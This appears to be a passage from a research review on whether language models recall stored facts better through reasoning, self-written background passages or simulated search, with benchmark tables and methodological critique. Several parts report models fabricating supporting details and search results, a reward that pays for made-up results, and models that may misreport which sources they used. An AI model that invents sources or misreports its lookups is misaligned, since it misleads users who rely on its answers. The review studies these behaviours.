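There is some evidence that models make up facts after reaching a wrong answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, describe a trace in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b tried to recall when a scientist received an honour. It began with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Across a sample of incorrect answers on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low reasoning effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. Part of this difference arises because traces are longer at high effort, so an answer that appears after the same number of tokens comes proportionally earlier.

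Gekhman and colleagues also simulated choosing among a model's traces. Choosing only traces that contained facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct raised it further, to 31.3% and 59.8%.

The last step used web search to decide which traces to keep, so the model did not produce that part of the gain on its own. The first step, which needs only a model that can read the trace, accounts for 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.5 of the 2.9 gained on EntityQuestions.

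### Facts the model never stored

If writing helps by improving recall, it should help much more with facts the model has stored than with facts it hasn't. Calderon and colleagues could test this because they measured storage separately from recall.

A fact counted as stored, or "encoded", if the model passed either of two tasks in the storage test described earlier. The model read the Wikipedia passage up to the answer, then either finished the sentence or answered a direct question. A passage close to the training text is meant to give the model the best possible chance of reproducing what it has stored.

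The researchers turned reasoning off during this test because the model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored. A good guess can still count as a stored fact, since a passage of around a hundred words may contain enough clues, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. The test can also miss a stored fact if the model learned it from another text and fails to produce it in this one.

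Among facts that models trained to reason couldn't recall directly, reasoning recovered 40–65% of those that a test had found to be stored in the model. It recovered only 5–15% of the rest, or up to 20% according to another passage of the paper. The facts recovered from this second group may include inferences from related facts, lucky guesses and stored facts that the test missed.

The difference supports the recall explanation but doesn't prove it. A model that never stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer the answer. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, but think recall is the simpler explanation because each question asks for a single fact.

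Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth.

The pattern is similar for reversed questions. A model may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning cut this gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, which suggests the models had stored the link and had trouble only producing the answer.

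Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 11–12% of the facts, and longer reasoning may not help. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in 14 models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when the thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048.

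These results don't contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues compared shorter with longer reasoning and note that turning reasoning on can still help. They attribute the plateau to the data processing inequality, which rules out any gain once the model has drawn all the relevant information from its weights.

Longer reasoning made some models more willing to answer, which can lead to wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know." Most of the models had instructions to say this unless they were sure. At higher effort, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points. At lower effort, it had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong.

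### Training a model to recall

Developers mostly train reasoning on mathematics and code, so models may not have learned to reason well when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt found signs of this in four models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to GPT-5.2. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by 0.8 points on average, even though the models already reasoned by default. On mathematics problems, the same words slightly lowered the accuracy of three of the four models.

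They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with the reward described earlier. A separate model extracted one answer from each reply, and the researchers checked whether it contained the reference answer. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA. It also rose on datasets the model had not trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. On SimpleQA, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant.

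Part of the gain depended on the model learning from its own fresh attempts during training. When Ma and Hewitt instead trained it to imitate correct traces from the original model, its TriviaQA score reached only 63.8%.

The traces did not look better reasoned after training. Their average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often gave the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on "Abdul Hamid" and added a publication date. After training, the trace contained little more than the correct name, Rudyard Kipling. Training may therefore have improved direct recall as much as the use of written facts.

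Direct recall can improve without written reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had to answer immediately, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo 2 7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Prompting the models to reason step by step before this training helped less, and less consistently.

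Most of the improvement seems to come from making stored answers more likely. On Natural Questions, the trained models did about as well in one or two attempts as the untrained models did in 16 or 32, and the gap narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. The trained models also reached some answers that had been harder to produce, getting 6–13% of questions right in the same dataset where the correct answer had never appeared in 128 attempts before training. A few of these may be lucky guesses, but the training can't have supplied the tested facts.

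The method works only if the model sometimes answers correctly during training, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. On SimpleQA, where the untrained models answered about 4–5% of questions correctly, Yang and colleagues found no meaningful improvement.

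## Do self-written background passages improve answers?

Writing a background passage before answering sometimes improves a model's answers, but the gains vary with the model and the task and are often small. On medical exam questions, explanations from a more capable model helped more than the answering model's own. Self-written passages can also make answers worse. When one contradicted a retrieved passage, the 2023 models that researchers tested usually followed the self-written one, even when it was wrong.

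### Early claims

The facts in the previous section were part of a reasoning trace, whereas a background passage usually goes in the prompt, in place of search results.

Liu and colleagues proposed an early version, generated knowledge prompting, in 2022. The model writes commonsense statements about a question, then answers with the statements in view. In recitation, a method from Sun and colleagues, the model first writes out relevant background from memory. Both methods are meant to make stored knowledge easier to use.

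*Generate rather than Retrieve*, by Yu and colleagues, made a bolder claim, that written passages could replace retrieved ones. It reported that its method, generate-then-read, had exact-match scores of 71.6% on TriviaQA and 54.4% on WebQ, another set of factual questions. DPR-FiD, then a leading system that retrieved documents before answering, scored 4.0 and 3.9 points lower. To get varied passages, the researchers chose dissimilar prompts, so that each led the model to cover a different side of the question. Combining written and retrieved passages improved the results further.

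These comparisons suggest that a large model's memory could stand in for a 2022 search system on popular trivia. They don't show how much writing the passage improved the answers, because that requires comparing the same model with and without the passage.

### Which passages help, and for which models

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*, tested whether the style of a passage matters. They varied its tone (formal or conversational), its level of detail and its layout (with headings or in continuous prose). The eight resulting types ranged from something like a research paper to something like a social media post. GPT-4o rewrote Wikipedia passages in each style as examples, and the tested model then wrote its own documents from memory.

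The main model, Qwen2.5-32B, both wrote the documents and answered 500 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, FEVER and ELI5. FEVER consists of claims to mark as supported or refuted, and ELI5 consists of questions from a Reddit forum that need long answers. The researchers scored TriviaQA and FEVER by exact match, and HotpotQA and ELI5 by F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. They repeated the test with other models, including the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

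| Model and text it read | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | ELI5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, self-written (range of eight types) | 55.4–58.4 | 35.2–39.9 | 81.8–85.2 | 20.9–26.4 | 49.3–51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Wikipedia | 52.6 | 36.3 | 66.8 | 26.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-written (range of eight types) | 47.6–51.6 | 26.8–33.6 | 70.8–74.8 | 21.7–25.7 | 43.1–45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 49.2 | 31.5 | 83.0 | 25.8 | 47.4 |

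For Qwen, every type of self-written document beat Wikipedia on average, but most of the lead comes from FEVER. Without FEVER, the lead of the best types shrinks from 6 points to about 2. Qwen's FEVER score with Wikipedia is suspiciously low, since the much smaller Llama model scored 83.0% with retrieved Wikipedia passages and GPT-4o mini scored 91.0%. Qwen probably had trouble using the passages, which may have made its own documents look better.

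For Llama, Wikipedia beat all eight types on average. This fits the idea that self-written documents can only pass on what a model has stored, since a smaller model usually stores less. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader and varied the size of the model that wrote the documents. Documents written by the smaller models did not reliably beat Wikipedia or even no documents at all.

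The style results are less consistent. When the eight types are grouped by layout, Qwen averaged 51.4 with continuous prose and 49.8 with headings, while Llama averaged 43.6 with continuous prose and 44.6 with headings. On ELI5, Qwen scored 25.2 with conversational documents and 22.3 with formal ones. That difference may reflect tone more than information, because the reference answers come from Reddit and a casual passage could raise word overlap just by leading to a casual answer.

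The passage a model writes can change its answer. Qwen was asked in which sport Sarah FitzGerald was a world champion in the 1990s. It correctly answered squash after writing a formal document in continuous prose that described her as a squash player. But when it wrote a formal document with headings, it described her as a rower who won the mixed coxed four at the 1997 world championships, and then answered "rowing". The headings may not have caused the error, because the researchers sampled the documents with a lot of randomness, and another attempt at the same style might have named another sport.

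Li and colleagues also combined self-written documents with Wikipedia passages. For Qwen, joining the two unchanged moved the average by between −0.3 and +1.5 points compared with the self-written documents alone. Rewriting the Wikipedia passages in the style of the self-written documents before joining them gave gains of 1.1 to 2.2 points, with a best average of 53.6. They attribute this to matching styles, but their restyling prompts contained the question as well as the passage, so the rewritten text may also have been more focused on the question.

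Llama again differed, averaging lower when it read Wikipedia alongside any of the eight types than when it read Wikipedia alone. On FEVER, the simple combinations scored between 65.4% and 75.2%, compared with 83.0% for Wikipedia alone. The added documents seem to have drawn the model away from the evidence it had. Only plain encyclopedia-style documents, written as in generate-then-read, improved on Wikipedia, raising the average from 47.4 to 48.3.

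### Separating content from disturbance

An accuracy gain could come from a passage's content, from the extra computation or from an undirected perturbation. Yu and colleagues designed *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* to compare these possibilities. (They are a different team from the one behind generate-then-read.) After one sentence of a question's background text, they inserted one of five things:

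- Blank: as many spaces as the sentence has characters.
- Repeat: an exact copy of the sentence.
- Paraphrase: the same sentence in other words, written by GPT-5.4 mini.
- Self-explanation: a sentence of additional knowledge, written by the tested model.
- Teacher-explanation: a sentence of additional knowledge, written by GPT-5.4 mini.

In one law question, a mother is about to testify about what a motorcyclist told her in hospital after he hit her child. The self-explanation called her testimony "crucial in establishing the man's admission of liability", while the teacher-explanation described what happens when a witness takes the stand.

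The seven tested models were open-weight, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They answered medical exam questions (MedQA) and questions from five history, law and medicine subjects in a general knowledge test (MMLU), and judged whether real-world claims were true or false (DRUID). The researchers tried each insertion after every sentence, one position at a time, and averaged the results. The 1,270 MedQA questions alone gave 8,998 positions.

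For each question, the model assigned a probability to every answer option, and the most probable option counted as its answer. The margin measures how far the correct option is ahead of its closest rival:

m = log p(correct option) − log p(best wrong option)

The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong option 0.40, so its margin is −0.29. If an insertion changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35, the margin rises by 0.54 to +0.25 and the model's answer becomes correct.

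The sign-randomisation test checks whether such changes favour the correct answer more than they would if their direction were random:

1. Record the change in the margin at every position.
2. Toss a coin for each position. On heads, keep the change. On tails, reverse its direction but keep its size. In the example, tails gives −0.29 − 0.54 = −0.83, so the answer stays wrong.
3. Count the share of positions where the randomised changes would correct a wrong answer, and the share where they would break a right one.
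4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and find the range that holds 95% of the results for each share.
5. The insertion passes if it really corrected more answers than the top of the first range and did not break more than the top of the second.

The second condition is there because some insertions push a model away from whatever answer it already favours. These insertions correct unusually many wrong answers, but they also change unusually many right answers to wrong ones.

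For example, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on MedQA rose from 67.0% to 69.5% with self-explanations, which corrected the answer at 5.9% of positions and broke it at 3.4%. Changes of the same size in random directions would have corrected 3.5–4.2% and broken 2.3–2.9%. The self-explanations corrected more answers than chance would, but they fail the test because they also broke more. The teacher's explanations raised accuracy to 73.9%. They pass because they corrected 9.7%, well above the random range of 5.3–6.1%, and broke 2.8%, within the random range of 2.4–2.9%.

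These are the MedQA results for all seven models:

| Model | No insertion | Self-explanation | Passes? | Teacher-explanation | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.2 | 24.9 | no | 25.3 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9 | 49.6 | no | 54.9 | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.7 | 48.1 | no | 55.0 | no |
| OLMo 3 7B | 40.6 | 43.0 | no | 47.6 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 49.3 | no | 52.2 | no |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.0 | 69.5 | no | 73.9 | yes |
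| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.4 | 73.7 | yes | 76.8 | yes |

Each type of insertion had 21 combinations of model and dataset across the three datasets. Teacher-explanations passed in 8 of them, self-explanations in 6, blanks and repeats in 4 each, and paraphrases in 2. The six self-explanation gains that passed were small, at 0.3 to 1.2 points. The larger gains on MedQA, from 2.4 to 3.7 points, all failed.

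Text that failed the test could still improve answers. The teacher's explanations raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 9.3 points and corrected three times as many answers as they broke. They failed the test because they broke 4.7% of answers, while random directions would have broken at most 3.8%. Random directions would also have raised accuracy by about 4.7 points on average, so chance accounts for roughly half of the gain. The same is true of Gemma 3 27B's 2.5-point gain from self-explanations.

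Passing the test doesn't show that the text supplied information, since blank space also passed four times. The random ranges may also be too narrow. The test tosses a separate coin for every position, but insertions at different positions in the same question probably tend to push the model in the same direction. If so, there are fewer independent observations than the test assumes, and both passes and failures are less certain than they look.

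The gap between self-explanations and blanks is another measure of what the content contributed. On MedQA, self-explanations scored higher than blanks for all seven models, by 0.2 to 3.0 points and by about 1.6 on average. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 46.3% with blanks but only to 49.3% with self-explanations, so the content helped, though not enough to make up for the disturbance. Teacher-explanations scored another 3.9 points higher on average. On MMLU and DRUID, self-explanations beat blanks by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, and for some models they did worse. Teacher-explanations scored only slightly higher than self-explanations on MMLU, and lower on DRUID.

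So the content of a model's own explanations helped on medical questions but made very little difference elsewhere. The teacher's larger effect on MedQA fits the idea that it supplied knowledge the tested models lacked, although GPT-5.4 mini may also have been better at explaining facts they already had.

Most of the changed answers were ones the model had been unsure about, with margins close to zero. When an insertion could change the answer to a question, it did so at around half of the positions. Yu and colleagues tried to predict which positions would help from ten features of the sentence, such as its length and the number of names in it, but did no better than chance. Inserting text right before the question worked about as well as inserting it elsewhere.

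The model wrote its explanations without seeing the question or the answer options, so these results don't directly measure generate-then-read. Yu and colleagues withheld both so that an explanation couldn't just state the answer. But a model that hasn't seen the question can't choose facts relevant to it, and that choice may provide most of the benefit. A generate-then-read passage may therefore help more than these one-sentence explanations did, but it may also mislead more, since it can state a wrong answer. The study also left out models that reason before answering, so it doesn't show whether inserted text would help them beyond their own reasoning.

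### When a self-written passage contradicts a retrieved one

Many systems give a model both retrieved and model-written passages, which can disagree. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of which one models follow. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

For each question, a search system retrieved its top passage from Wikipedia, and the model wrote a passage of about the same length. The model then answered the question twice, once from each passage. The researchers kept only the questions where each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one answer was correct. They then gave the model both passages in random order and asked the question again.

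This procedure produced two groups of questions. In one, only the model's own passage led to the right answer, and in the other, only the retrieved passage did. A model that could always tell which passage was right would score 100% on both. The actual scores were:

| Model | Natural Questions: own passage right | Natural Questions: retrieved passage right | TriviaQA: own passage right | TriviaQA: retrieved passage right |
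|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% | 94.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% | 94.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2% | 18.6% | 92.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 21.5% | 81.2% | 22.2% |

When the retrieved passage was right, all four models answered correctly less than a quarter of the time, even though each had answered all of these questions correctly from that passage alone.

The preference hurt GPT-4 less than the low scores suggest. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's own passage was the right one in 1,120 of the 1,883 conflicts, or 59%, so always following it would have beaten always following Wikipedia. GPT-4 got about 61% of the conflicts right overall, slightly better than if it had always followed its own passage. Llama 2 7B also preferred generated text, even though its own passages were right in only about half of the conflicts. It answered about 47% correctly, slightly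 worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

Tan and colleagues measured this preference as (g − r)/(g + r), where g is the share of answers that matched the generated passage and r is the share that matched the retrieved one. A score of 1 means the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 means it always follows the retrieved one. A better search system barely changed the score. On questions where the retrieved passage was never wrong, Llama 2 7B scored 0.50 with passages from the search system and 0.47 with passages that people had picked out as containing the answer.

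The models also preferred passages by other models over retrieved ones, though usually less strongly than they preferred their own. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which most strongly preferred text by the closely related Llama 2 13B.

### Why the generated passage wins

A model might follow its own passage because the passage matches the answer it would give without one. To test this, Tan and colleagues asked each question without a passage and kept only cases where this direct answer differed from the answers in both passages. Among the cases kept for GPT-3.5, the retrieved passage was right for 457 questions from Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 followed the generated passage in 67.8% of these cases, the retrieved passage in 12.9%, and gave its direct answer in 0.9%. The preference score was 0.68, about the same as before the selection (0.66).

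Agreement with the direct answer therefore doesn't explain the preference. The model's weights might still favour the generated answer in some weaker way, since the model produced it when asked for a passage. In these 457 cases, writing a passage led GPT-3.5 from one wrong answer to another, which it then preferred to correct evidence.

Tan and colleagues found better support for two other explanations. One is that generated passages resemble the question more closely than retrieved ones do. They measured resemblance partly by the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In the TriviaQA cases where the retrieved passage was right, the index averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. A passage written to answer a question tends to reuse its wording and often states an answer in the form the question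 asks for, while a Wikipedia passage may use synonyms or require an inference. The preference for generated passages was generally stronger in cases where the gap in resemblance was larger.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers tried to vary resemblance directly but struggled to get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

The other explanation is that generated passages are usually complete, while retrieved ones may begin or end in the middle of a thought because search systems often cut articles into blocks of fixed length. The researchers let the models write longer passages and cut them to the length of the retrieved ones, keeping the resemblance to the question about equal. On Natural Questions, this lowered GPT-3.5's preference score from 0.75 to 0.48, which means it went from following the generated passage about seven times as often as the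 retrieved one to about three times as often. Llama 2 13B's ratio fell from about four to one to about 1.5 to one. Completeness thus explains part of the preference, but a clear preference remained after the cuts.

If resemblance and completeness are the main causes, the preference should largely disappear when a model rewrites a human passage. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The models rewrote 1,000 human passages from each of two question sets while keeping the facts the same. When the original and the rewrite both contained the right answer, the models showed little preference for their own version. In this part of the study, the researchers asked the model which passage it had used, and models may report this inaccurately.

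In a stronger part of the study, the researchers put a false answer into the model's own rewrite and left the true one in the human passage, so they could tell which passage the model had followed from its answer instead of relying on its report. GPT-3.5 followed the true human passage in about 70% of cases and Llama in 67% to 81%. Some of this reflects prior knowledge. On questions from Natural Questions that GPT-3.5 had failed in all five attempts without a passage, it chose true passages over false ones 58.6% of the time, not far above chance.

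Chen and colleagues then had the models write new passages directly from a question and its correct answer, which made the text fit the question closely. In samples of 100 passages, GPT-3.5 now chose the generated passage over the human one in 86% of cases on one question set and 75% on the other. Llama did so in only 38% and 57%.

The two studies are consistent, at least for GPT-3.5. The model did not strongly prefer text just because it had written it, but it did prefer text that closely matched the question. Self-written background passages match closely almost by definition, because the model writes them in response to the question, while retrieved passages rarely do, because their writers had never seen it.

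### Newer models and their own text

No one seems to have directly repeated Tan and colleagues' experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the preference in current models is unknown. Newer models may handle conflicting sources better, but the general problem seems to remain. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples in which parts of the context conflicted, for instance because one part was outdated or false. They concluded that current models still fall short at resolving such conflicts.

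*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides newer evidence that models respond differently to their own text. It measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading various replies to the same 20 prompts. Five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters were all less uncertain when reading their own replies than when reading any other model's. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters. It was also absent in a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

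G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. A model's own text is rarely surprising by this measure, and low surprise makes the model's next predictions more confident. A false passage could therefore do more harm when the model wrote it, because the model would continue from it more confidently. But the experiment measured only confidence about the next token, not whether the answers were right or which of two sources a model would rely on. The effect was also strongest when the text was in the assistant's own turn, whereas generate-then-read usually puts the passage in the prompt.

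Search systems may also favour generated text before the answering model sees it. Modern systems often use a trained model to choose passages, and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews studies in which such systems ranked model-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces part of this preference to the training examples. Passages labelled as relevant differ from the others in fluency and in how specific their words are, and model-written text differs from human text in similar ways, so a search system can learn to favour the style along with the relevance. Choosing training examples with smaller style differences reduced the preference, as did removing the associated component from the system's internal representation of a passage.

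## Can a model serve as its own search engine?

A model can write a search query, write the results itself and then answer from them. Training makes it better at this. On older trivia questions, small models trained this way score about as well as similar models that use Google. They score far lower on facts their weights don't contain, including almost everything newer than their training data.

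### How simulated search works

Simulated search uses no search engine. In their prompt, Fan and colleagues tell the model that it can call a search engine, but that it "should return the top searched results" itself.

These results can look real. For the question of who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*, a trained version of Llama 3.2 3B wrote three results, two credited to Wikipedia and one to IMDb, which all named Barbara Windsor. It then wrote a second query and three more results with the same name. The answer was correct, but all six results came from the same weights, so treating them as six sources would be the double counting described earlier. (A later section covers models that report lookups they never made.)

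The search results a model writes for itself can also be fluent and false. Fan and colleagues twice asked Qwen3-32B who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* is. The model wrote results naming Andrzej Munk as a director in one run and Andrzej Wajda in the other. Each time it then gave a name for that man's mother, and both answers were wrong.

Fan and colleagues trained models on this format with a method they call self-search reinforcement learning, or SSRL. With a real search engine, training aims to maximise:

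E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π(y | x, R) ‖ π_ref(y | x, R))

Here x is the question, y is the model's response, r is the reward and R is the retrieved text. E is the average over questions and responses. The KL term measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from its original version, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. In self-search, the model writes R as part of its response, so R disappears from the formula:

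E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Without R, the response depends only on the question, the weights and chance, so the data processing inequality applies fully when the trained model answers a new question. Training does bring in outside information, because the reward depends on the correct answers to the training questions.

The reward has four values:

- 1 for a correct answer in the right format
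- 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format
- 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format
- 0 for a wrong answer in the wrong format

The format check requires the response to begin with reasoning, follow each query with a non-empty block of results, and end with an answer. Nothing checks whether the results are true, so a model that makes them up still earns the full reward if its answer is correct.

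Fan and colleagues also left the self-written search results out of the training update, so that training directly adjusted only the reasoning, queries and answers. This improved scores. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the search results instead, the average score of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 35.2% to 21.9%, and training collapsed after about 100 steps. The lower score might mean that the model needs to improve its search results as it learns to use them, but it may reflect the instability more than worse search results.

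### A separate model as the search engine

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used simulated search only for training in *ZEROSEARCH*. A separate model with fixed weights generates the search results during training, and the trained model uses Google during testing. The goal is to save money. They estimate that about 64,000 training queries would cost $586.70 through a commercial search service and $70.80 with a 14-billion-parameter simulator.

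The simulator's prompt contains the question and its correct answer, so its documents can carry information that neither model has stored. The prompt also asks for either "useful" or "noisy" documents. The share of noisy documents grows during training:

p_i = p_s + (b^(i/m) − 1)/(b − 1) × (p_e − p_s)

Here p_i is the probability of a noisy document at step i of m, p_s and p_e are its starting and final values, and b is 4. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probability rose from 0 to 0.75 and was 0.25 halfway through. The model could therefore learn the task with good documents before it received noisy ones.

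Qwen2.5 3B averaged 34.5% on the test after training with a 14-billion-parameter simulator, 32.8% after training with Google, and 30.5% after training with a 3-billion-parameter simulator. So a simulator can teach a model how to search. But every model used Google in the test, so these scores don't show that a simulator can replace a search engine when someone needs an answer.

Later work found that what a model learns depends on how the simulator behaves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model with a simulator that left details out of its search snippets. That model learned to open more full pages, about 4.0 per task, while a model trained on live search learned to open fewer, about 1.5. The simulator-trained model scored 50.3% on a test of broad information gathering, compared with 45.6% for the model trained on live search. *SearchGym* (2026) describes ZeroSearch's approach as often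 insufficient for long, complex tasks, and *DeepStress* (2026) warns that model-written documents may be cleaner and less varied than real search results.

### Self-search compared with real search

Fan and colleagues tested self-search on six sets of questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, and four sets that require combining facts (HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle). An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. They compared self-search with ZeroSearch, with reasoning-only training without a search format, and with Search-R1, an earlier method by Jin and colleagues that trains a model on searches of Wikipedia. The ZeroSearch and Search-R1 models used Google in the test.

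The table shows average scores in percent. "Base" models had no instruction tuning before this training. The last two columns leave out Bamboogle for reasons explained below.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 3B without Bamboogle | 8B without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only, instruction-tuned | 26.5 | 38.6 | 27.6 | 36.9 |
| Search-R1, instruction-tuned | 28.2 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 38.1 |
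| Search-R1, base | 32.6 | 40.4 | 35.2 | 41.3 |
| ZeroSearch, instruction-tuned | 28.5 | 41.5 | 30.6 | 41.8 |
| ZeroSearch, base | 34.0 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 30.9 |
| Self-search, instruction-tuned | 35.2 | 43.1 | 34.6 | 40.9 |
| Self-search, base | 30.5 | 34.4 | 30.6 | 34.7 |

Self-search has the highest six-set average for both models, but this depends on Bamboogle, where the methods may not have been tested on the same questions. Self-search's Bamboogle scores of 38.4% and 54.4% equal 48 and 68 correct answers out of 125. Search-R1's scores for the 3B model, which Sun and colleagues give as 19.44% and 27.78%, don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 125, but they equal 14 and 20 out of 72. When Bamboogle is excluded, the best versions of ZeroSearch and Search-R1 both have higher averages than self-search, though only slightly for the 8B model.

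The lead is also specific to Llama. With the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, self-search averaged 30.2% and Search-R1 averaged 35.9%. Fan and colleagues conclude that Qwen simulates world knowledge less well than Llama, although it is usually better at mathematics and code.

The comparison with reasoning-only training should show whether writing queries and results helps the model recall what it has stored. Neither method gives the model any outside text at test time, so retrieved information can't explain a difference between them.

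For the 3B model, the gap is 8.7 points, but other differences in training may explain part of it. The reasoning-only scores match those published by Sun and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm by default and a reward based on word overlap. The algorithm alone could account for about half of the gap, since switching it lowered the 3B model's self-search score from 35.2% to as little as 30.7%. For the 8B model, self-search was ahead by 4.5 points, and the comparison is probably fairer because Fan and colleagues describe using the same algorithm and similar settings for both methods.

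Even this gap doesn't show that the content of the results helped, because the search format also leads the model to break a question into parts and write more tokens before answering. Replacing the self-written results with filler would help separate these effects.

### Adding real search results

The trained models already write queries in a standard format, so Fan and colleagues could replace the self-written results with real ones without further training. They replaced the first result, up to three results, or all of them. They also tested the models on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a harder set.

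| Model | Six sets, self-written | First result real | Up to three real | All real | SimpleQA, self-written | SimpleQA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 2.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 4.0 | 51.0 |

Real search results raised Qwen2.5 7B's average by up to 17.7 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's. Qwen probably benefited more partly because it had recalled fewer of the answers on its own, but this can't explain why Llama's average fell. On TriviaQA, Llama scored 62.6% with its own results and 50.6% with up to three real ones, while Qwen rose from 44.4% to 64.4%.

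Llama 3.1 8B therefore seems to be worse at using real results. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differ too much from the text it wrote in training. Self-written results are usually short and directly address the query, while a search engine may return fragments that mention the topic without answering it. This explanation is incomplete because the smaller Llama model had the same kind of training and improved with real results. It also doesn't explain why the 8B model did worst with up to three real results and partly recovered when all were real.

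Real search matters a lot when a model can't recall the facts. On SimpleQA, none of the four models answered more than 7% of the questions correctly from self-written results. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which improved least, scored five times higher with real results.

### The right answer among a thousand

Fan and colleagues also tested models before this training, sampling up to 1,024 self-search responses per question. With 1,024 responses, Llama 3.1 8B answered 87.2% of Bamboogle questions correctly at least once, about two and a half times its score with a single response. Its average score across the test sets rose from 25.5% with one response to 67.8% with 1,024.

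A user needs one answer and can't tell which of the 1,024 is correct without checking them against something. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, improved only slightly as the number of responses grew. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer, generating more responses won't change which answer is most common. The 87.2% is therefore how often a judge who already knew the correct answer could find it among the responses.

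As noted earlier, varied guessing can raise pass@k too. If a model has a probability p of giving the right answer on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,024 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^1024

If p is 1 in 500, this chance is 87%. A model that picks a year at random from a given century has p = 1/100, and will almost certainly name the right year at least once. Yes-or-no questions are even easier, because two attempts can cover both answers. One HotpotQA question asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that Derrickson was Canadian and answered no. In another, it wrote that both were American and correctly answered yes.

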